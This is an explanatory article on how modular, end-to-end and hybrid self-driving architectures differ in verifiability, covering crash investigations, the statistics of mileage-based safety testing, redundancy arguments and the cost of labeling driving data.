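# How Data Costs and Funding Shape Whether AI Systems Can Be Verified

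## What makes one AI architecture easier to verify than another?

Self-driving software turns readings from cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. A modular system does this with parts that have defined jobs, such as detecting objects and planning a path, and people can read and test what each part passes to the next. A monolithic network goes from sensor input to driving output with no required human-readable stage in between. Hybrid systems fall between these two designs, combining learned components with readable intermediate outputs or separate safety checks.

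The difference matters because a developer has to build a safe car and also give regulators, passengers and its own managers good reason to believe that it is safe. Engineers call this second task assurance, which means using tests, analysis and records to justify confidence that a system is safe enough. Two cars with the same true crash rate could still differ greatly in how much anyone could show about their safety. A similar problem arises with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose behavior also comes from layers of learned numbers to which no engineer assigned a meaning.

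### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose a car is driving at 25 mph past a parked van when a pedestrian steps out from behind it. The car covers about 11 meters a second, so detecting the pedestrian half a second late uses up more than 5 meters of road. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, gives nearly the same example in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He describes an object appearing from behind a parked car and says "milliseconds really matter." If the car brakes late, engineers will want to know why.

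Engineers can trace an event through a modular driving system stage by stage. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical stages as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception might output "pedestrian, 14 meters ahead, moving left at walking pace." Prediction then adds the pedestrian's likely path over the next few seconds, planning adds a braking maneuver, and control turns the maneuver into brake commands. An engineer can check these outputs in order and look for the first wrong one, which *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists as an advantage of modular design.

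A real record of this kind exists for a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, it switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and predicted that she would stay where she was. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, and then a design rule meant to guard against false alarms suppressed braking for one second.

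The modular design let investigators identify the rules that had failed, and Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. But the design did not make the car safe, because preventing the crash would have required someone to look for the error beforehand.

A monolithic network records much less about the same event. The engineer has the camera images that went in, the steering and braking that came out, and a very large set of unlabeled numbers in between. Perhaps nothing in the network responded to the pedestrian until her whole body was in view, or perhaps something responded earlier, but the network acted as if she would wait. These two failures need different repairs, and a modular log would distinguish them, but here both produce the same late braking.

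Engineers can still edit the recorded scene, for instance by removing the van, and run the network again to see whether it brakes sooner. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists such edits as a way to find the causes of failures, though an expensive one to apply widely. Engineers can also train the network to produce readable side outputs. According to a social-media post by Merritt, a weak but specific source, Tesla's engineers can prompt its model for objects, road boundaries and traffic lights, and the car does not use these outputs to drive. A side output that showed the pedestrian would be evidence that the information was somewhere in the network, but would not show that the network used it in deciding when to brake.

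Waymo's system is a hybrid. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one component that combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It produces a list of objects, along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose format the network learns in training. A second component, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. A third uses both components' outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path, which a separate validation layer checks. In the van example, an engineer could read when the pedestrian entered the object list, what path the system proposed and whether the validation layer accepted it. But the engineer couldn't read the embeddings, which may have influenced the proposed path more than the list did.

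A driving system's module can produce a readable output that is correct but has little to do with what the car does. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) reports that in studies of ParaDrive, a research system, the planned path did not depend equally on all the modules before it, and that engineers can remove some of them without making the driving worse.

A Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, was in a situation close to the van example on January 23, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, says a nine-year-old crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles near a school. The car, with nobody inside, was going 17 mph before it braked and struck her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the system detected the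 child as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car had slowed to under 6 mph at contact. A readable object list lets a company make such a claim about detection, though this claim rests on Waymo's reading of its own data. The claim also doesn't settle whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, because a car can identify every visible object correctly and still be going too fast for a street where children may be out of sight. The federal road-safety regulator is asking whether the car was cautious enough, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

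### End-to-end training and monolithic design

In a March 2025 interview, Dragomir Anguelov, who heads AI foundations at Waymo, rejected the idea that "end-to-end" means "monolithic" (TWIML AI, *Waymo's Foundation Model for Autonomous Driving with Dragomir Anguelov*, 2025). Understanding AI reports him as saying that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy and that "you can still have modules and train things end-to-end." Writers on self-driving often treat the two terms as the same thing. For example, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) presents end-to-end driving as a design in which a single learned module replaces all the others.

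A little notation makes the point plainer. Let x be the sensor readings, z = f(x) the output of the perception part, and a = g(z) the path that the planning part chooses. Developers can train f on scenes in which people have labeled the objects, and train g separately. Or they can compare the final path g(f(x)) with good driving, compute an error L, and adjust both parts to reduce it. The second procedure is end-to-end training. The correction reaches f by passing back through g:

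∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂a) · (∂a/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside f. Nothing in the formula settles whether z is a list of pedestrians and vehicles or a string of numbers with no agreed meaning. Developers who want z to be readable can add a penalty M for getting the objects wrong and train on L + λM, where λ sets how much the penalty counts.

UniAD is one such system. *A Survey on Large Language Model-empowered Autonomous Driving* (2024) classes it as "modular end-to-end." Its designers kept separate tasks, such as detection, tracking and mapping, and organized them all around the final plan. Guan and colleagues note that many influential end-to-end systems keep intermediate structure.

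Dividing a system into named parts is not enough to make it verifiable either. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida describes a design that Mathias Pillin, chief technology officer of Bosch Mobility, presented at a conference. It has blocks for perception, fusion and planning, which Bosch can train end to end, and the interfaces between the blocks adapt during training. When someone in the audience asked how interpretable those interfaces were, Pillin gave no clear answer. Even when the blocks are labeled, training can produce interfaces made of numbers that nobody can interpret. A system is easier to verify if some stage between input and action has a meaning that people can check, and if the action depends on that stage.

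This question is hard to answer from outside a company. Tesla and the British developer Wayve emphasize the simplicity of their monolithic designs, but Understanding AI notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system." The publication suggests that both companies may be playing down their modules to impress investors.

A readable stage can also discard information that the system needs. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* gives the example of a ball in a residential street, where a sensible driver slows down because a child may come after it. If the object list leaves out balls, the planner receives no information about the ball. End-to-end training lets the system keep whatever information helps it drive, including information no engineer thought to name.

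### Where safety evidence comes from

Developers bring their evidence together in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023), it includes an explanation of the system, the methods used to develop it, the metrics used to validate it and the results. For the van example, a safety case might start from the claim that the car avoids hitting a pedestrian whenever braking in time could prevent the collision. The developer could then divide this claim into steps, with separate time limits for detection, planning and braking. That only works if the developer has evidence about each step. Otherwise, it has to support the claim directly with evidence of how the whole car behaves.

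A learned system can have a safety case too. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops argument templates for systems that connect images, language and driving actions in a learned model. Architectures differ in the evidence available to fill these templates, which comes from four sources.

One way to verify a system is to inspect its intermediate outputs, as in the Tempe timeline. This can reveal a wrong classification or prediction, but Guan and colleagues caution that correct intermediate outputs do not guarantee a safe final action.

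Engineers can also test each component separately by giving it tasks with known answers. They might run the perception component on thousands of recorded scenes with half-hidden pedestrians and count how many it misses. Understanding AI describes Waymo's modules as testable in this way because engineers know what each one should do. Such tests can miss faults that arise between components. The NTSB notes that in Tempe the software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The problem came from how classification, prediction and the braking rule worked together.

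A runtime check is a separate mechanism that tests each proposed action against limits while the car is driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes its validation layer this way, with limits based on physics and traffic law. Developers can also add such a layer to an end-to-end system, and Guan and colleagues expect that practical systems will need one. They also warn that a check that is too strict can make the car freeze, while one that is too permissive catches little. In the van example, the check can reject a path that runs into the pedestrian only if it has her location. If it gets that information from the same perception component that missed her, it will not reject the path.

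The last source is the count of failures in use, which is available for every architecture because it requires no knowledge of what happens inside the system. Waymo, for instance, publishes comparisons between its crashes and human benchmarks. But serious crashes are rare, so a meaningful count requires a great many miles, and the results may not apply to new software. Phil Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Yoshida that a Waymo rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle" and that any claim applying the old safety data to it would be suspect.

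Who was responsible for the driving also matters. In supervised miles, the software drives and a person in the car is responsible for intervening. In driverless miles, which Waymo calls rider-only miles, no one in the car has that job. The Tempe car was supervised, and its design relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. A supervised record therefore measures the software and the person together, because the person may or may not prevent a crash that the software would have caused. The Santa Monica car was driverless, so its record measures the system alone.

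Waymo's Dolgov says in *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024) that an end-to-end model can quickly yield a good demonstration or a driver-assistance system, but that removing the driver takes far more work. The company now holds that no quantity of supervised or simulated miles can replace driverless ones. Waymo has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, and Axios notes in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the standard the company wants others to meet favors its own head start. Waymo's argument seems sound as far as the Tempe case goes, but the company has an interest in making it.

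### A claim in three links

If a readable stage makes assurance easier, why would a developer do without one? The ball in the street suggests a technical answer. There is also an economic one, which has three links:

1. Economics influenced architecture. Labeling costs, fleet size and funding pushed developers toward one design or another.
2. Architecture limited the available evidence. A developer without readable stages could not inspect them or test parts separately, and had to rely more on the behavior of the whole car.
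3. Earlier investment made the choice hard to reverse.

Each link could fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test.

Koopman's explanation to Yoshida gives some initial support to the first link, between a developer's economics and its choice of architecture. He said end-to-end learning lets a company employ fewer people to label objects and fewer programmers to connect modules. The link would look doubtful if developers with similar budgets and fleets had chosen different designs, if developers in very different positions had chosen the same one, or if records from the time gave engineering reasons for the choice. There is already some evidence against it. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, has said that the company gave up its modular approach, which was easier to debug, because "codifying human values was really difficult." His account deserves limited weight because he is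 an executive describing the decision after the fact. Understanding AI provides stronger evidence against the link, having found that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve are all moving toward end-to-end training despite their very different businesses. Economics may have mattered more at the start than it does now.

It would count strongly against the second link if engineers had produced evidence for a monolithic network as strong as a good modular system allows. A proof that covered a range of road conditions might be strong enough, and *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) pursues proofs of this kind for end-to-end steering. Guan and colleagues judge that formal verification of large driving networks remains much less developed than benchmark testing. Tesla, according to Teslarati, has built tools to make its network interpretable and testable, and the link would weaken if such tools let engineers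 predict failures. It would also weaken if the readable outputs of modular systems often turned out to have little influence on the driving.

The third link needs two terms, path dependence and lock-in. Path dependence means that earlier investments affect present choices by changing the costs of the alternatives. Lock-in means that changing course costs so much that a developer keeps a design it would not choose afresh. It would be evidence against lock-in if a developer had invested heavily in one architecture and then replaced it at a bearable cost. Tesla and Waymo are possible examples. Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network in 2024, as Nebot and Berrio Perez recount. Waymo has merged many specialized modules into a few large models. Neither case rules out path dependence, since earlier investments may still have shaped what each company changed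 to. A company that keeps its architecture is not necessarily locked in either, because the architecture may simply work. To establish lock-in, one would have to show that the company would choose something else if it were starting today.

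## How much driving does it take to show that a system is safe?

A developer whose system lacks readable stages has to base most of its safety case on counting crashes, so it matters how much driving the count requires. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock used US road statistics to calculate that showing safety by counting deaths would take at least hundreds of millions of miles.

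### Counting miles without a failure

Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile, where a failure can mean a death, an injury or a crash. The chance of driving a mile without a failure is R = 1 − F. If every mile carries the same risk and no mile affects another, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is Rⁿ.

A car exactly as dangerous as the benchmark could still have a clean record through luck, and the test has to be long enough to make that luck rare. Call the desired confidence C. With C = 95%, the tester accepts a 5% chance that such a car gets through, so Rⁿ = 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of miles:

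n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and ln(R) is almost exactly −1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing ln(0.05), which is about −3.0, by ln(R) gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. If one death occurred during the test, the same reasoning would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's roughly 200 million driverless miles would fall short even if they all counted toward a single test.

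Passing this test would show only that the car is no more dangerous than human drivers. Measuring how dangerous it is takes far longer. After x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x as a fraction of the estimated rate, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock repeat the calculations for more common events:

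| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

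Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so measuring the injury rate takes proportionally fewer miles. A developer can therefore learn about its crash rate fairly soon. But to infer a death rate from it, the developer would have to make an assumption about how often its crashes kill, and a computer's crashes may not resemble a person's. The benchmark for human drivers has also fallen, from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used.

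### When the software changes

All these figures apply to a car that stays the same throughout the test, but developers change their software constantly. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a low accident count loses its statistical value as soon as the code changes.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, combined this objection with a much stricter target. All three worked for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They put the risk of human driving at one death per million hours and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, or one death per billion hours. At 30 mph, that is one death per 30 billion miles. Both the human death rate and the mileage are rough. Kalra and Paddock's rate is one death per three million hours at that speed. A car exactly at the target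 rate would have a 37% chance of driving 30 billion miles without a death, so showing with 95% confidence that a car meets the target would take about 90 billion miles without one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing "a single line of code" in the planning software would require the developer to collect the driving data again. Other drivers react to what a car does, so recordings made with the old planner cannot show how they would react to the new one. The researchers do not think simulation solves the problem either. Suppose a simulator reproduces the crash rate of today's software almost perfectly, and the next version very occasionally makes an odd move that confuses human drivers. If the simulator does not model that confusion, it will miss the resulting crashes, despite its accuracy on the earlier version.

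But discarding all the miles driven before a change seems too harsh if the change is small. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) allow for losing only some of that evidence. Their method starts from what an assessor believed before the road test. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it was at least as safe as a human driver. One who was only 10% sure would need 476 million.

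If the developer updates the software after those 69 million miles, an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no new miles. An assessor who is 99% certain needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% certain needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. This is because the assessor began with a strong belief about the old version itself, but has only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse.

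This means a system's architecture can affect how many miles of driving are needed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car without using machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A developer that can show what an update changed and what it left unchanged also has a stronger case for counting miles driven before the update.

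Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, have since changed their target. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), they ask for failures to be at least as rare as with human drivers, which is far less demanding than a thousandfold improvement. They say a developer must also eliminate unreasonable risks, since human statistics include drunk and careless driving.

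### Testing parts instead of the whole

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had already proposed a way around the mileage problem in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). They first show why testing a system only as a whole takes so much data. Let ε be the highest acceptable failure rate. A system that fails twice that often produces, on average, one failure in every 1/(2ε) samples. With far fewer samples, a tester will probably see no failures and cannot tell this system from one that meets the limit. The number of samples must therefore grow in proportion to 1/ε, and training the system probably takes several orders of magnitude more.

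They then split a failure into events that have to coincide. To hit another vehicle because of a detection error, a car must meet a vehicle in a dangerous position and also fail to detect it. If the detector is at least as good with dangerously placed vehicles as with vehicles in general, then

P(failure) ≤ P(dangerous position) × P(missed vehicle).

Both events on the right are much more common than crashes, so a tester can measure them with much less data.

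A second detector allows another multiplication. Let A be the event that a camera-based detector misses a vehicle and B the event that a radar-based one does, and suppose that the car is in danger only if both miss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not require the two to be fully independent. They require only that a radar miss makes a camera miss at most c times as likely as usual, which gives

P(A and B) ≤ c × P(A) × P(B).

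Independent detectors have c = 1. If c = 1.1, three detectors that each fail once in a million samples would all fail together about once in 10¹⁸ samples.

What remains is to bound each part's failure rate from its own test. If a part has no failures in m independent samples, its rate is at most 4 ln(1/δ)/m, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Take two redundant parts, each with no failures in 100,000 samples, and ask for 95% confidence overall. The tester splits the 5% between the parts, so δ = 0.025 and each bound is

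4 × ln(40) / 100,000 ≈ 0.00015,

or about 1.5 in 10,000. If the parts are independent, their joint failure rate is at most the product, about 2.2 in 100 million. Testing the pair as a single system to the same standard would take about 138 million clean samples by Kalra and Paddock's formula. The factor of 4 even makes the 2016 bound looser than it has to be. With Kalra and Paddock's formula for each part as well, the product would be about 1.4 in a billion.

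If c = 100, the bound rises to 2.2 in a million. If the two detectors always fail together, the bound for the pair is 1.5 in 10,000, the same as for one detector alone.

Failure rates multiply only when parts are redundant, so dividing a system into modules doesn't help by itself. In a chain where perception feeds planning and both have to work, failure rates add up, and two parts with the bounds above would have a combined bound of 3 in 10,000. A classical pipeline with one detector and one planner gets none of the benefit of redundancy. Two monolithic networks, one driving from cameras and the other from radar and lidar, could get it in principle if testers could recognize a failure of each and the car could drive safely on either. So the 2016 comparison between end-to-end and modular design partly compares one system with several.

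Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applied the idea to sensing in 2017. Three subsystems, each using a different technology, decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous, so the system errs only when at least two are wrong at once. If each subsystem's probabilities of missing a real danger and of raising a false alarm are both at most p, the combined error rate is at most 6cp², where c is larger when the subsystems' errors are more correlated. For a target of one error per billion hours, they conclude that each subsystem needs roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving. At 30 mph, that is about 3 million miles instead of 30 billion, and a developer can reuse the recordings after an update.

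Mobileye built a product around this argument. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company describes two development fleets, one driving with cameras alone and the other with radar and lidar alone, and promises validation in tens of thousands of hours instead of millions. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, made the same case for Intel, which then owned Mobileye. He multiplied the failure rates of two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours to get one joint failure in 100 million hours. The company's commercial interest is a reason to examine the assumptions closely, but it doesn't affect the proof, which anyone can check.

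### Do redundant parts fail independently?

Different types of sensors have different weaknesses. Metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras, and bad weather affects cameras more than radar. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect cameras to miss objects and lidar to mistake particles in the air for objects.

This argument doesn't cover faults unrelated to the physics of the sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists software faults that freeze or delay the data before the system combines it, and calibration faults that shift positions while every sensor appears healthy. Errors within one channel can also be correlated. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a camera system's position and velocity errors are correlated because the system calculates an object's velocity from its changing position.

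Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, directly tested whether small image-recognition networks make independent errors. They trained pairs of networks on handwritten letters and measured the correlation between their errors, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (the two always fail together). The correlation was 0.71 when both networks trained on the same images and 0.58 when they trained on separate images. Giving them different architectures made almost no difference. Penalizing shared mistakes brought the correlation below 0.3, but accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. As a simplified test of using different sensors, they showed each network three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and the correlation was about 0.25.

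Their formula shows how little correlation the argument can stand. For two parts that each fail at a low rate p, with correlation ρ,

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

This makes c about 1 + ρ/p. In the example of the two detectors, c = 100 corresponds to a weak correlation of about 0.015. With a correlation of 0.25, the bound for the pair would be about 3.7 in 100,000, only four times better than for one detector alone.

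Recognizing letters and digits is very different from perceiving traffic, and a camera differs from a radar much more than one view of a digit differs from another. Real sensors may therefore well do better, as Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge. But they calculate that showing the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. The method is meant to avoid collecting that much data, so a developer has to defend independence with engineering arguments about sensors, training data and shared software.

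Combining the sensors early rules out testing separate channels. Gottschalk and colleagues note that a single network that takes in every sensor can only be tested directly. That would apply to the Waymo component that merges camera, radar and lidar readings, unless Waymo also has channels that it can test separately.

### What counts as a sample, and who labels it?

The bound also depends on how much the 100,000 samples differ from one another. A camera running at 30 frames a second records that many in under an hour, but neighboring frames are nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer than 100,000 independent tests. Gottschalk and colleagues guess that frames 10 meters apart are mostly independent. At that spacing, 100,000 frames cover 1,000 kilometers, which still includes very little variety in weather, streets and people.

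The amount of driving each sample represents matters just as much. A rate of 2.2 failures in 100 million samples means one failure in about 46 million hours if each sample represents an hour of driving, but one in about 13,000 hours if each represents a second. No one would accept the latter as a rate of fatal errors.

Samples also have to resemble the situations in which failures are dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that a detector does no worse with dangerously placed vehicles than with others, because vehicles directly ahead are close and easy to see, while unusual ones are more likely to be at the side of the road. That is plausible for vehicles on a highway, but in Tempe the unusual object was a woman pushing a bicycle in the car's path. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is also close, but mostly hidden until the last moment. For cases like these, a tester would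 need samples of the dangerous situation itself, which are scarce.

Counting a part's failures also requires someone to determine the right answer for every sample. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labeling one frame costs between €0.78 and €22.50, so 100,000 frames would cost between about €78,000 and €2.3 million, which a well-funded developer can afford. They also estimate that using labeled frames to show directly that a perception system is much safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion frames and cost €1.16 trillion, even on their most favorable assumptions. That cost equals a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

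Two fully independent subsystems would cut the requirement to 52 million frames, or about €40 million at the same price. A correlation of 0.01 raises it back to 37 billion frames and about €29 billion. A developer that labels its test data therefore saves a great deal of money if its subsystems are independent, which gives outsiders a reason to ask how well it has supported that claim. A developer that tests only the whole car avoids most of this expense because it can identify crashes without annotation.

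### What if every part works and the car still fails?

The final step in the 2016 argument goes from the parts to the whole car. Suppose the car has several safety functions, such as avoiding vehicles and avoiding pedestrians, and that all of them work at least half the time, as they would in any usable car. Then

P(car fails) ≤ 2 × (sum of the functions' failure rates) + P(car fails when every function works).

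Testing the parts can make the sum very small, but it puts no limit on the last term. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say this term covers events beyond the developer's control, such as a tire exploding, and assume it is close enough to zero.

Critics of modular design would include much more in that term. The ball in the residential street is one example. Because the interface has no way to represent the ball, every part can pass its test while the car drives too fast toward a child who is about to appear. The blog post *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reproduces Tesla's case for end-to-end training, which includes the complaint that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is "ill-defined."

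Mobileye accepts part of this criticism. In its investor slides, the company says that fixed abstractions reduce the risk of overfitting to the training data but may leave a system unable to "reflect the full richness of reality." It still thinks the abstractions are worth using. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that end-to-end systems often need orders of magnitude more data for marginal improvements, which is slower progress than classical theory predicts. This is a good reason to use abstractions, but it does not establish how often a particular set of them leaves out something that matters.

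The low rate of joint detector failures makes the whole car safe only if that last term is also small. If the car fails once in a million samples when every part works, its overall failure rate is about one in a million, even if the two detectors fail together only twice in 100 million. Without further assumptions, the only way to measure such failures is to run the whole car and count them. Showing that they are rarer than 2.2 in 100 million would take about 138 million samples without a failure, as many as testing the pair of detectors directly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues try to avoid this by proving that a planner that keeps to a safe-distance rule will not cause a crash. But the proof starts from a description of the scene, so it cannot cover what the description leaves out.

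## How did the cost of data push developers apart?

Testing a detector on its own takes far less driving than testing a whole car, but it requires labels that show what the detector should have found, such as boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, lines along lanes and the color of each traffic light. A developer that trains a network to copy human drivers needs far fewer labels, because the car already records how its driver steered and braked.

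### The price of labeling an hour of driving

The training error L + λM combines L, the error in the planned path, with M, the error in the object list. M requires more expensive data than L. If the human driver's path is treated as correct, the car's log is enough to calculate L, but someone has to label the objects before M can be calculated. A monolithic network can avoid this labeling by training on L alone.

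Recorded driving still costs money to use. 42HOW (2022) reports that Tesla had 30 petabytes of video, which would take 100,000 graphics processors an hour to process. Developers also have to pick out the good driving, and Nebot and Berrio Perez note that they add some labeled data, but nobody has to look at every frame.

Labeling by hand is much slower. According to *DeepBbox* (2019), drawing a flat box around an object in an image takes a median of 7 to 35 seconds, or up to 55 seconds including time to redraw boxes that fail a check. Driving software usually needs three-dimensional boxes, which also give an object's distance, size and orientation. Published times for drawing these vary widely. *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024) cites 114 seconds for an experienced annotator, 30 seconds with a detector's help, and 1.5 seconds for the average user of one annotation tool.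 *Leveraging Pre-Trained 3D Object Detection Models For Fast Ground Truth Generation* (2018) explains that the 114-second figure comes from an indoor dataset. That paper's own method, in which a person clicks on an object and a trained model produces the box, took 3.7 seconds per click.

The Waymo Open Dataset, which Waymo publishes for researchers, gives an idea of how many boxes an hour of driving needs. It has 12 million three-dimensional boxes in 1,150 clips, according to *VRSO* (2024). The clips last 20 seconds each and have labels ten times a second, so the whole dataset covers only about 6.4 hours. One hour therefore contains 36,000 frames and about 1.88 million boxes, or 52 per frame. *Exploring Diversity-based Active Learning for 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives US market rates of 12 cents per frame and 4 cents per box, which makes the price of labeling an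 hour

36,000 × $0.12 + 1,880,000 × $0.04 ≈ $80,000.

The amount of human work depends on how much software helps:

| Way of producing a box | Seconds per box | Hours of work per hour of driving |
|---|---|---|
| By hand (indoor scenes) | 114 | 60,000 |
| With a detector's help | 30 | 16,000 |
| One click per object | 3.7 | 1,900 |
| Annotation tool, average user | 1.5 | 780 |

At 4 cents a box, an annotator who spent 114 seconds on each one would earn $1.26 an hour, so the market rate makes sense only if software does most of the drawing. An empty highway would cost less to label because it has few objects, and labeling two frames a second instead of ten would bring the price down to about $16,000. Boxes are fairly simple labels, though. Assigning every part of a single image to an object or surface can take up to 90 minutes, according to *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning*.

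Mobileye's researchers wanted 100,000 hours of driving to test a sensing subsystem. Labeling it all at $80,000 an hour would cost $8 billion. A developer could save most of that by labeling only dangerous moments, but it would first have to find them.

### Labels as an answer key

Developers train a part of the system on labeled examples, then test it by comparing its output with the labels on other examples. They keep the test examples out of the training data because a part may do well on examples it has trained on without having learned anything general. The same annotators, tools and written guidelines can produce both sets, so a developer that already labels data for training can label test data at little extra cost.

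*AI Transparency* (Bagnell, 2024) explains how Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, uses this. If a truck fails to move at a green light, engineers can compare the software's predictions about the light and the other drivers with what was there, correct the one that was wrong, and test the correction on labeled examples of the same problem.

Bagnell, who works at Aurora, argues that checking predictions separately takes exponentially less data. To check whether the software reads traffic lights correctly, testers don't need every combination of light color and surrounding traffic. Three colors and ten other features of the scene with three possible values each make 177,147 combinations, but testers would need to cover only the three colors. The reduction is smaller to the extent that the rest of the scene affects how the software reads the light. Testers also have to vary features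 that do, such as a truck blocking the view or a low sun behind the signal.

A human driver's log is also an answer key, but for the whole driving task. If a person braked 12 meters before a pedestrian and the network would have braked at 9, you can measure the difference from the log, but you can't tell whether the network detected the pedestrian late or reacted late. Some differences aren't failures, since two safe drivers may take different paths around the same parked van.

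A developer that avoids labels in training thus tends to end up unable to test parts of its system separately, so the cost of data affects what evidence is available later. But the price of labels can't fully explain why a developer lacks them for testing. A test set can be much smaller than a training set, and labeling 100,000 frames costs at most a few million euros by Gottschalk and colleagues' estimates. Even with those labels, a monolithic network has no intermediate output to compare them with unless engineers add one.

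### Five developers and their data

Mobileye paid for labels on a large scale. Its co-founder Amnon Shashua once said that the company had 600 people annotating images and expected to have 1,000 or more, according to Teslarati's *Mobileye CTO on Building Autonomous Driving Systems*, though these figures are old. Shashua acknowledged that an end-to-end system needs no image annotations, but he still preferred to divide the task because he thought end-to-end systems handled rare situations badly.

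Tesla also had a large annotation team, with about 1,000 labelers in 2021, according to CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021). Tesla had brought the work in-house and, as CleanTechnica (2021) notes, hired people in California instead of paying lower prices abroad. Two companies with annotation teams of about the same size later emphasized opposite designs, so the cost of labeling staff can't have determined the choice by itself.

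The companies differed more in their access to cars. Mobileye sells its systems to carmakers, so the data it can collect depends on its agreements with them. Tesla makes the cars, writes the software and can request recordings from its customers' vehicles. According to Tesla's safety page, its US fleet has over three million vehicles, which people drive manually for more than 30 billion miles a year. Those manual miles are the obvious source of examples for a system that learns by copying human drivers.

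The supervised miles also counted on the safety page passed 10 billion in May 2026, and Carscoops reported that more than a million cars had the software. By November, Tesla put the total at over 27.5 billion kilometers, or about 17.1 billion miles, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026). That fits the pace in Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, which reports a billion miles in 24 days during August.

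Tesla's yearly figures are harder to reconcile. Teslarati, citing data that Merritt shared, gives 6 million supervised miles for 2021 and 4.25 billion for 2025. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, gives nearly 2 billion for 2025. EVwire describes the *Article 39* dataset as covering the United States and Canada, and driving in other countries seems unlikely to explain the gap, which is more than half of the higher total. The dataset may also leave out some cars or software versions. Even the lower 2025 figure is about ten times Waymo's driverless mileage to date.

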